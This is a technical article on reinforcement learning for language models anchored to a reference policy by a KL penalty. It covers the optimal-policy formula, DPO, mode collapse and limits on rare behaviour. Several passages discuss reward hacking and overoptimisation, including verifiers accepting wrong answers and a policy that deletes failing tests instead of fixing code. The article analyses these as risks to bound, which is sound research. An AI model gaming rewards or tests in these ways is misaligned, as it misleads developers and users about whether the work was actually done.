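# Reinforcement Learning on Language Models That Start from a Reference Policy

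## How reinforcement learning builds on an existing language model

In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule gives each of a system's outputs a number, called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. A language model first learns to write by predicting a very large body of existing text, then usually learns to imitate example answers, and only then trains on scores for its own answers. Much of what reinforcement learning can achieve therefore depends on the model it starts from. Developers often keep a frozen copy of that model, called the reference policy, and keep the trained model close to it by subtracting a penalty from the reward for moving away. How much protection this provides is disputed, and some developers have stopped using the penalty.

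### Models, answers and scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the response's tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. Here the action is the complete response, so the language model is the policy.

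A base model has been trained only to predict text, and it continues a prompt rather than answering it. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. Much of that change in format comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on a curated set of prompts with good responses. Reinforcement learning can begin from either a base model or an SFT model, and the model it begins from is called the starting policy.

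The scores come from either a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a neural network that imitates human judgement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed people four continuations of the same text and asked them to pick the best. They then replaced a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained the model to give the chosen continuation the highest score. About 5,000 such choices were enough for simple matters of style. A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects an answer. For a competition problem whose answer is 117, it returns 1 if the language model's final answer is 117 and 0 otherwise.

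Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, which needs costly preference data. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) points out that reward models can also be exploited. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the same loop with a verifier in place of the reward model. RLVR therefore suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

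### One training step

A training step begins with a prompt. The policy generates several responses, the reward model or verifier scores them, and a weight update raises the probability of responses that scored above average and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose the policy answers an arithmetic question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct response is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. These differences, called advantages, determine the direction and size of each response's contribution to the update.

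The mathematics behind this is short. Training should increase the expected reward J, but J is a sum over every response the model could possibly write, and nobody can compute that. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way round it. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the gradient of J becomes an average over the policy's own samples:

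∇J = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) ]

A batch of sampled responses is enough to estimate this gradient. The formula never differentiates the reward, so the reward can be a pass/fail test. Subtracting the average reward makes the estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the expected gradient, because probabilities sum to one and ∇ log π therefore averages to zero over the policy's samples.

Two algorithms are common in this field, and they differ mainly in how they estimate the average reward that each response is compared with. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually trains a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. Either can make several updates from one batch; Ziegler and colleagues went over each batch four times. After the first update, the sampling policy, which is the version of the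 model that wrote the responses, is slightly older than the version being trained. Unlike the reference policy, which usually stays fixed for the whole run, the sampling policy changes with every new batch.

### Why training cannot start from random weights

Reinforcement learning needs a pre-trained language model in practice, though not in principle, because a network with random weights would almost never produce a correct answer to reward. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used chooses among 50,257 tokens. If an untrained network gives them all roughly equal probability, it produces a particular five-token answer about once in 3 × 10²³ samples. At a billion samples a second, that would take about ten million years. If a million different wordings counted as correct, it would still take about ten years to earn one reward on one prompt. A trained model that gives each of the five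 tokens a probability of one half produces the same answer about once in 32 samples.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states that, in general, the expected number of samples needed to draw a best response is one divided by the probability that the policy gives to the set of best responses. The paper also notes that when rewards are 0 or 1, the estimated gradient is exactly zero unless the batch contains a correct response. Subtracting the average reward does not help, because every reward in a batch of zeros equals the average.

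Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried reinforcement learning from a random policy on summarisation, translation and image captioning, but could never make it converge in a reasonable time. They attributed this to the random policy's high perplexity, which is roughly the number of likely candidates for each next word. On their data, a random model had a perplexity near 10,000 and a trained one about 50. This 200-fold difference per word compounds to about 10²³ over a ten-word headline. They therefore trained the model on next-word prediction first, then gradually switched to reinforcement learning.

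A little pre-training is not always enough for reinforcement learning to work. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) reports four runs in which a randomly initialised model had several epochs of next-word prediction before reinforcement learning was added. The reward never rose, and the text soon turned to nonsense. But the amount needed can be surprisingly small. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a model with one billion parameters and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. The 18% describes only the runs that worked, and some runs on checkpoints this early did not improve at all.

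Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the dependence on the starting point more directly by rewarding open Qwen models only for producing one film quotation word for word. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples before training, and still never did afterward. Training raised the rate from 0.48% to 10.0% in Qwen3-1.7B and from 3.52% to 99.9% in Qwen2-7B. These models also differ in size and generation, so their starting rates alone may not explain the results. A second test on Qwen3-8B gives better evidence. When the team first used SFT to plant the quotation in that model, so that it began at 42.8%, the same training took it to 100%.

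With a finer-grained reward, the starting model can learn from getting some of the steps right, even if it never finds the whole solution. Clay and colleagues found that a pass/fail reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate on one competition mathematics problem from 3.9% to only 10.2%, while partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. However, they tested a single problem with a scoring scheme built around its known solution, and few real tasks come with such a scheme.

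### What the earlier model supplies

Reinforcement learning uses the earlier model in three ways. First, the earlier model supplies the initial weights, so the policy starts with grammar, factual knowledge and perhaps an answering format. Second, it supplies the first responses to be scored, because the policy and the earlier model are identical at the first step. These responses will not include an answer that the earlier model practically never writes. Third, a frozen copy of the earlier model can serve as the anchor, which is used only to compute how probable each response would have been before training began.

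In his lecture, Lambert names GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models of 2026, as examples of training without a penalty for distance from a reference policy. Dropping the penalty removes only the frozen copy of the earlier model. The new model still starts from the earlier model's weights and learns first from what that model tends to write.

The reference policy can differ from the model that supplied the initial weights. Huang and colleagues study methods that replace the reference policy at intervals with the latest version of the policy being trained.

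### Measuring the distance: KL divergence

Anchoring a policy π to a reference policy π_ref requires a measure of how far apart they are, and the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x, it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses y sampled from π. If a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, the reference policy might give each a probability of 0.5, while the policy after some training gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The KL divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

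| Answer | π_ref | π | Log ratio | Log ratio × π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.588 | 0.529 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.609 | −0.161 |

The last column sums to 0.368, which is KL(π || π_ref) in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models' probabilities match for every answer.

KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense because it depends on the order of the two models. Averaging over samples from the reference policy instead gives KL(π_ref || π), which here is 0.511. If the policy abandons B, KL(π || π_ref) rises only to 0.693, while KL(π_ref || π) becomes infinite. If instead the reference policy gave B a probability of just 0.001 and training raised it to 0.5, KL(π || π_ref) would be 2.76, and it would grow without limit as the reference probability approached zero. KL(π || π_ref) therefore penalizes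 the policy much less for giving up one of the reference policy's answers than for writing what the reference policy would almost never write.

That is the direction that the usual training objective contains:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π || π_ref)

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes distance from the reference policy. Suppose answer A earns a reward of 1 and answer B earns 0. Before training, the policy matches the reference policy, which gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the objective is 0.5. If β is 0.5, moving the probabilities to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B raises the objective to 0.9 − 0.184 = 0.716. If β is 2, the same move lowers it to 0.164, and training would settle much closer to the reference policy. If β is 0, only the reward counts. The best compromise for each β has an exact formula.

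In practice, a program can apply the penalty by subtracting β times the log ratio from each response's reward. In the example, this lowers the reward for answer A by 0.588β. It raises the reward for answer B by 1.609β, because the policy now gives B less often than the reference policy did. Both changes push the policy back towards the reference.

### Where the penalty came from

The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to sequence models in *Sequence Tutor*. Earlier projects, including that of Ranzato and colleagues, had trained models on data before starting reinforcement learning, but then let the rewards overwrite what the models had learned. Jaques and colleagues worked on melodies and molecules, where hand-written rewards such as rules of music theory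 capture only part of what makes an output good. They therefore initialised their networks with a trained network's weights and kept another copy fixed as the prior. Their objective divides the reward by a constant c and subtracts the KL divergence, which is equivalent to the formula above with c in the role of β. Ziegler and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-2, using rewards learned from human choices. They used the penalty to keep the output varied and close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores were still meaningful. In the style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the labellers judged only style. For vividly descriptive writing, they aimed for a divergence of 6 nats over continuations of about 24 tokens. At that divergence, the trained model typically gave its own text about 400 times the probability that the reference policy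 gave it, or about 1.3 times per token. People preferred the trained model's text to the starting model's in 86% of comparisons. In a companion experiment with an automatic sentiment score, a larger allowed divergence led to higher reward but less natural text.

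## Theory: the model that reward and penalty together select

For any β above zero, exactly one policy maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β), which grows with the reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, so the probabilities add up to one. Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference".

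Suppose the reference policy writes one of three solutions to a mathematics problem: a popular wrong one with probability 0.70, a standard correct one with probability 0.29 and an unusual correct one with probability 0.01. A verifier gives the wrong solution a reward of 0 and each correct solution a reward of 1. At β = 0.5, exp(1/β) is about 7.39. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.70, 2.143 and 0.074, which sum to Z = 2.917. Dividing by Z gives the new probabilities, 0.24, 0.735 and 0.025.

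| β | Wrong | Standard correct | Unusual correct | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.400 | 0.014 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.735 | 0.025 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.967 | 0.033 | 1.20 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0.967 | 0.033 | 1.20 |

### Deriving the formula

The derivation needs only the definition of KL divergence. For a single prompt, the objective is one average over the policy's own answers:

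J(π) = E[ r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y) ]

Taking −β outside the average and combining the reward with the reference probability gives:

J(π) = −β E[ log π(y) − log( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) add up to Z instead of one. Each product equals Z times π*(y), so log Z can come out of the average:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

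The term β log Z does not depend on the policy. The KL term is zero only at π = π*, so the objective reaches its maximum, β log Z, there. Maximising the objective is therefore equivalent to minimising KL(π || π*). This divergence measures how far the policy is from its target, unlike the penalty, which measures how far it has moved from the reference.

The worked example confirms this at β = 0.5. The reference policy scores 0.30, since it is right 30% of the time and incurs no penalty. A policy that always writes the standard correct solution gets the full reward of 1, but its KL of 1.24 nats lowers its score to 0.38. The optimal policy scores 0.76 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.535, which equals 0.5 × log 2.917.

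Lambert points out that the equivalence holds only when the penalty is part of the objective. When β is zero and the verifier is pass/fail, there is no unique best policy. A policy earns 1 whether it always writes the standard solution, always writes the unusual one or alternates between them. Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that any positive β breaks this tie. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. The filtered model is closer to the reference than any other policy that is never wrong. In the example, its KL is 1.204 nats, compared with 1.238 for always writing the standard solution and 4.605 for always writing the unusual one.

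Dymetman also gives a formula that makes β easier to interpret. If the reference policy passes the verifier with probability A and the desired pass rate is μ, then:

β = 1 / [ log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A) ]

A 90% pass rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. The same β therefore gives different pass rates on easy and hard prompts, and comparing β across starting models is not very informative.

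### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and divides by a constant. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π* as a posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

A likelihood can't exceed one, so their derivation uses rewards that are never positive. We can meet this condition in the example by subtracting 1 from every reward, which leaves π* unchanged because exp(r/β) and Z shrink by the same factor. At β = 0.5, the likelihood is then 1 for each correct solution and exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 for the wrong one. A person would make the same update after hearing "this solution is acceptable" from a witness who approves every correct solution and 13.5% of wrong ones. Lowering β makes the witness more reliable.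 *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update as modest under a strong penalty and as equivalent to taking the observation as absolute truth under a very weak one.

On this reading, the penalty makes the goal a whole distribution of texts. Korbak and colleagues note that without the penalty, if a single text earns the highest reward, the best policy writes only that text. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training had explored every possible text, so they treat this collapse as a separate problem from reward hacking.

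Under this reading, the choice of target is also separate from the method of reaching it. Reinforcement learning adjusts weights until the policy approximates π*. Rejection sampling instead draws answers from the reference policy, without changing its weights, and discards those that the verifier rejects. In the example, this samples exactly from the filtered model and takes an average of 3.3 attempts per accepted solution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

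Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They reason that reward maximisation without KL minimisation leads to degenerate text, while KL minimisation works well without reinforcement learning, so the KL part must account for the success of the combination. The evidence available in 2022 supported the premise about degenerate text better than current practice does, since GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were trained without the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing β. It also doesn't explain why reward in RLHF runs grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

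### Equal rewards keep the reference policy's odds

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β )

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals one and their odds stay the same as under the reference policy. The standard solution is 29 times as probable as the unusual one in every row of the table. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe the optimum as a filter that changes the total probability of the accepted answers but not their relative probabilities.

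The same applies to answers that the verifier accepts by mistake. If the unusual solution is wrong, it still makes up one in thirty accepted answers both before and after training, whatever β is. But its absolute probability rises from 1% to as much as 3.3%, because training moves probability from the rejected solution to the accepted ones.

The filter property holds for each prompt separately, so the share of false passes pooled across prompts can change even when the property holds. Suppose a model passes an easy prompt 90% of the time, always legitimately, and a hard prompt 10% of the time, with half of those passes being false. False passes are then 5% of all passes. If filtering raises both pass rates to 100%, false passes become 25% of the total, although the false share of each prompt's passes has not changed. Li and colleagues found a rise of this kind, 5.7 percentage points, from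 pure filtering in their own small test environment. Someone who sees only the pooled share could mistake such a rise for growth in reward hacking.

When rewards differ, β determines how much extra reward makes up for a low reference probability. Suppose the unusual solution receives a reward of 1.5, perhaps because it is shorter. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) shows that two answers are equally probable when the gap in reward equals β times the gap in log reference probability. Here that means 0.5 = β × log 29, or β ≈ 0.15. Above that value, the standard solution remains more probable. The unusual solution has a probability of 0.84 at β = 0.1 and 0.999 at β = 0.05.

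### Answers the reference policy never gives

An answer with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under the optimal policy, because multiplying zero by any finite number gives zero. A KL penalty in the usual direction therefore limits the optimal policy to answers the reference policy can produce.

This limit is weaker than it sounds for language models, since they normally give every possible text some tiny probability. Suppose a problem's only correct solution has a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰. At β = 0.5 the optimum raises that to about 7 × 10⁻²⁰, which makes no practical difference, but at β = 0.02 it raises it to about 98%. Actual training would almost certainly never sample the solution, and the formula does not account for that difficulty.

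GX-Chen and colleagues also solve for the optimal policy under the reversed penalty, KL(π_ref || π). This policy can include answers that the reference policy never gives, provided they have a higher reward than any answer it does give.

### Does the objective itself cause the loss of diversity?

Models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this can happen even without bad data or faulty algorithms, because the optimal policy is usually not diverse. They call a policy diverse if it gives a high probability to every high-reward answer.

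They argue that if two answers are equally probable under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, setting β to 0.001, which they describe as common, makes the better one e¹⁰⁰ times as probable, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times. A reward model seldom gives two answers exactly the same score, so a small β in effect selects a single winner. A verifier does produce ties, but tied answers keep their relative odds under the reference policy, so an unusual correct answer stays as rare relative to the standard one as it was before. Lowering β doesn't change those odds. Better optimisation doesn't help either, because it only brings the policy closer to the same target.

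The argument is more convincing for reward models than for verifiers. When a verifier gives all correct answers the same reward, the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities from the reference policy. The diversity among correct answers is therefore unchanged, and "designed to mode collapse" overstates the case.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the problem to the direction of the divergence, arguing that minimising KL(π || π*) makes a policy concentrate on one peak of the target and miss the others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from fitting a simple shape, like a single bell curve, to a target with two peaks. A flexible enough model can match both peaks using either direction. Reversing the penalty doesn't help with ties either. In the worked example at β = 0.5, it gives probabilities of 0.289, 0.687 and 0.024, and the ratio between the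 correct solutions is again 29 to 1.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the penalty opposes. This is consistent with the formula, since a larger β spreads probability more widely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to contradict both accounts with a proof that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof correctly shows that if the reference policy gives every answer a nonzero probability, so does the optimum. But that probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, which is too small for the answer to appear in practice.

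GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the optimum becomes diverse. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a high-reward answer z that the reference policy finds probable. Every answer y whose reward reaches a chosen threshold then receives a new reward:

r(z) + β( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

The added term exactly offsets the reference policy's preference for z. In the example at β = 0.5, the standard solution keeps its reward of 1 and the unusual one receives 1 + 0.5 × log 29 ≈ 2.68. The new optimum gives each of them a probability of 0.43 and the wrong solution 0.14.

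To test this, the team rewarded the language model Qwen2.5-3B for producing either "1" or "2". With ordinary rewards, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. A test on open-ended chat with Qwen3-1.7B gave a less clear result. MARA scored 1.45 on a reward model not used in training, against 1.32 for GRPO. It averaged 4.14 distinct kinds of answer against GRPO's 3.96, a difference smaller than the standard errors of about 0.25.

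MARA also removes a safeguard against verifier errors. If the verifier mistakenly accepts the unusual solution when it is wrong, ordinary training at β = 0.5 leaves it at 2.5%, while MARA raises it to 43%. The method suits tasks with a trustworthy reward and many good answers, such as molecule search, on which the team also tested it.

Other remedies change the penalty. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability more evenly, brings the reference odds closer to even. If the bonus has the same coefficient as the KL penalty, odds of 29 to 1 become √29 to 1, or about 5.4 to 1. *SAGE* reshapes the reference policy to favour underrepresented lines of reasoning at points where the model is uncertain. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues for replacing KL with other measures of divergence.

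### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for π* can also be solved for the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to train on human preferences without a reinforcement learning loop. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Like the expected reward, Z(x) is a sum over too many responses to compute, but preference data make it unnecessary. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer y_w to answer y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards, and equals σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. The loss for one comparison is then:

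−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

Minimising this loss raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with both measured against the reference policy. In the worked example, the optimum at β = 0.5 has a log ratio of 0.93 for the standard solution and −1.07 for the wrong one. The difference is 2, and multiplying it by β gives 1, which is the gap between their rewards. The language model's log ratios therefore give the difference in reward between two answers without a separate reward model.

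Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, but it still needs the reference policy, whose probabilities appear in every term of the loss. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that wrote the compared answers as the reference. If that model isn't available, they fine-tune a substitute on the preferred answers. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

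The equivalence with RLHF depends on having enough comparisons to determine the rewards. If the data contain only one comparison between two answers, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their log ratios widens and never reaches a minimum. The reference policy is still in the formula, but it no longer stops the trained policy from moving away.

### More than one reference policy

A developer may want to stay close to several models at once, for example one that is good at code and another that is good at conversation. The objective can subtract a weighted sum of KL penalties, one for each reference policy, with weights αᵢ that add up to one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution. The formula for π* stays the same, but a weighted geometric mean of the reference policies, scaled to sum to one, takes the place of π_ref:

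π_ref,1(y|x)^α₁ × π_ref,2(y|x)^α₂ × …

A geometric mean favours answers to which the models assign similar probabilities. Suppose a second reference policy also assigns probability 0.70 to the wrong solution, but 0.01 to the standard solution and 0.29 to the unusual one. With equal weights, the combined reference assigns 0.87 to the wrong solution and 0.067 to each correct one. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy is then correct only 53% of the time, compared with 76% for either reference policy alone. Combining the models makes the mistake harder to remove because both assign the wrong solution a high probability but favour different correct solutions.

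If any reference policy gives an answer zero probability, the optimum does too. Reversing the penalties replaces the geometric mean with an ordinary weighted average, which keeps every answer that at least one reference policy can give. The same paper extends the analysis to DPO.

### What the theory assumes

The formula describes the best of all possible policies, which a neural network may not be able to represent. Dymetman illustrates this with a very small model that writes sequences of three symbols. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, but the model's choice of last symbol depends only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the filtered model. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on three of the nine valid sequences, those that repeat one symbol throughout. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one. The same model could have come much closer to the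 filtered distribution, but only by producing more invalid sequences, and at a small β the lost reward outweighs the benefit of being closer. Real language models are far more flexible, and Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction for them.

The theory also assumes that training reaches the optimum. Li and colleagues note that when two answers earn the same reward, ordinary gradient ascent without a penalty raises the probability of the more probable one faster. If each solution in the worked example has its own adjustable parameter, the odds between the correct solutions rise from 29:1 to more than 400:1 by the time the wrong solution has fallen to 1%. A penalty would eventually restore the original odds, but a small one has only a weak effect. At β = 0.001, the filtered model scores only 0.00003 higher than a policy that always writes the standard solution, a difference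 that sampling noise easily hides. This may be why runs in the test with "1" and "2" ended with a single number, when the formula would have kept the base model's odds.

Finally, the derivation finds the best distribution for each prompt separately, as if changing the answers to one prompt didn't affect the others. But a language model uses the same weights for all prompts, and Li and colleagues found that this sharing can push a wrongly accepted answer above or below the level that the filter property implies.

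## Theory: what staying close to the reference does and does not guarantee

Developers who keep a policy close to a reference policy usually hope that behaviour the reference almost never shows will stay rare. A limit on KL divergence guarantees this to some degree, whatever the reward or network, but the guarantee is much weaker than the word "close" suggests.

### What a KL budget allows

Suppose training keeps KL(π || π_ref) at or below K nats. Take any set of answers, such as all those that delete a failing test instead of fixing the code. Let p be the set's total probability under the reference policy and q its total probability under the trained policy. Sorting answers into two groups, inside and outside the set, can only lower the KL divergence, so:

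K ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

When this is multiplied out, the part q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q) is never below −log 2, and the part (1 − q) log(1/(1 − p)) is never negative. Using these two limits and rearranging gives:

q ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/p)

For a one-in-a-million behaviour and a budget of 10 nats, the bound is 10.69/13.82, or about 0.77. Solving the first inequality exactly gives 0.76, and a policy can reach that figure by scaling up the probability of every answer in the set by the same factor. Ten nats can therefore make a one-in-a-million behaviour the usual one, and 13.8 nats can make it certain. The bound falls slowly as the behaviour gets rarer, because it depends on p only through its logarithm. At 10 nats, it drops below 1% only for behaviours rarer than about 10⁻⁴⁶⁴.

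Ten nats is a small amount for a language model. The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens comes to 10. The divergence doesn't have to be spread evenly. Nearly all of it can come from a few early tokens that commit the policy to an unusual answer, with the policy following the reference from there. Averages over prompts can also hide large shifts, since a mean of 0.1 nats could be 10 nats on 1% of prompts and zero on the rest.

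Most developers set β rather than K, but β also implies a limit on KL. The optimal policy's KL penalty is never larger than the reward it gains over the reference, so with rewards between 0 and 1 its KL is at most 1/β. That limit is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001, and the second is too loose to constrain the policy much.

Best-of-n sampling helps show how large these KL values are. It draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward, without any training. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that its KL from the reference policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. The true KL can be far lower. If the reference policy has only two answers, each with probability 0.5, the KL cannot exceed 0.69 for any n, while the formula gives 3.6 for n = 100. Where the formula is accurate, the 6 nats that Ziegler and colleagues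 aimed for correspond to picking the best of about 1,100 answers, and 10 nats to the best of about 60,000.

Best-of-n is nevertheless much safer than its KL implies. It can return a one-in-a-million answer only if that answer is among the n samples, which happens at most 6% of the time for n = 60,000. A trained policy with the same KL could return it 76% of the time. Errors in the reward model can still make best-of-n worse. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs problems in which the resulting loss is at least about 0.17 × ε√n, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's answers.

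### Reward errors with heavy tails

The rare-event bound limits how often the policy misbehaves, but not how much measured reward a rare answer can receive. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the measured reward U as the true value V plus an error X, and shows that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. With heavy-tailed rewards, some policies get arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL from the reference.

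The construction moves a small share of the answers above a high reward threshold t. If the share is 10/t, this adds about 10 to the average reward. The table shows how far the policy ends up from the reference for a heavy tail, where the reward under the reference policy exceeds x with probability x⁻³, and for a light, exponential tail.

| Tail | Threshold t | Share moved above t | Reference probability above t | KL (nats) |
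|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁻³ | 1,000 | 1% | 10⁻⁹ | 0.15 |
| x⁻³ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0003 |
| e⁻ˣ | 1,000 | 1% | 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 9.9 |
| e⁻ˣ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10⁻⁴³⁴²⁹⁴ | 10.0 |

Raising the threshold brings the KL divergence needed for the same gain close to zero under the heavy tail, but leaves it at about 10 nats under the light tail. In the second row, 99.999% of the answers follow the reference policy's distribution, so if true value has a light tail, its average barely changes while the measured reward rises by 10. The closed-form optimum doesn't exist under the heavy tail because its normalizing constant Z is infinite.

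Light tails give a much better result, provided that the error is independent of the true value. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The optimal policy then raises the average of each by 1/β, so half of the measured gain is real, and lowering β raises the average true value without limit. The result can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the error averages zero at every level of quality, but varies for answers of middling quality and is always zero for the rest. Selecting for higher scores then favors middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores.

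They also looked at the tails of two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling reveals little about extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, despite being about 13 nats from Llama.

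These two models showed no sign of the catastrophic case. But the test measured rewards rather than errors, and a better search might find higher scores. The team thinks that independence fails in practice, which would explain why overoptimisation occurs even with light tails. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist. Training still has to find them, and it will not sample an answer with a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁸ by chance.

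The theorem does not apply to a pass/fail verifier, because a reward of 0 or 1 has no tail. The rare-event bound still applies. If a trick with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy passes the tests, 10 nats of KL divergence are enough to make it the trained policy's most common answer. Bounding a reward can also distort it. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose reward, if capped, would no longer reflect the size of very large gains and losses.

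A 2026 reply, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues), keeps the unbounded reward but measures distance with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an order α that includes KL as the limit α → 1. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average ratio π/π_ref over the policy's answers. In the first two rows of the table it is 11.5 and 18.4, so it rises where KL falls towards zero. The paper proves that bounding Rényi divergence keeps the measured reward finite for tails that shrink like exp(−x^θ), for any positive θ, which includes many heavy tails but not power laws such as x⁻³. A finite measured reward does not prove that the true value went up. In the paper's experiments, with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward through particular tokens, higher orders kept measured and true reward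 closer together than KL did.

### The reference policy is only an imitation

All of this assumes that the reference policy is trustworthy, but that policy is a network trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitator can guarantee much less than staying close to the people it imitates.

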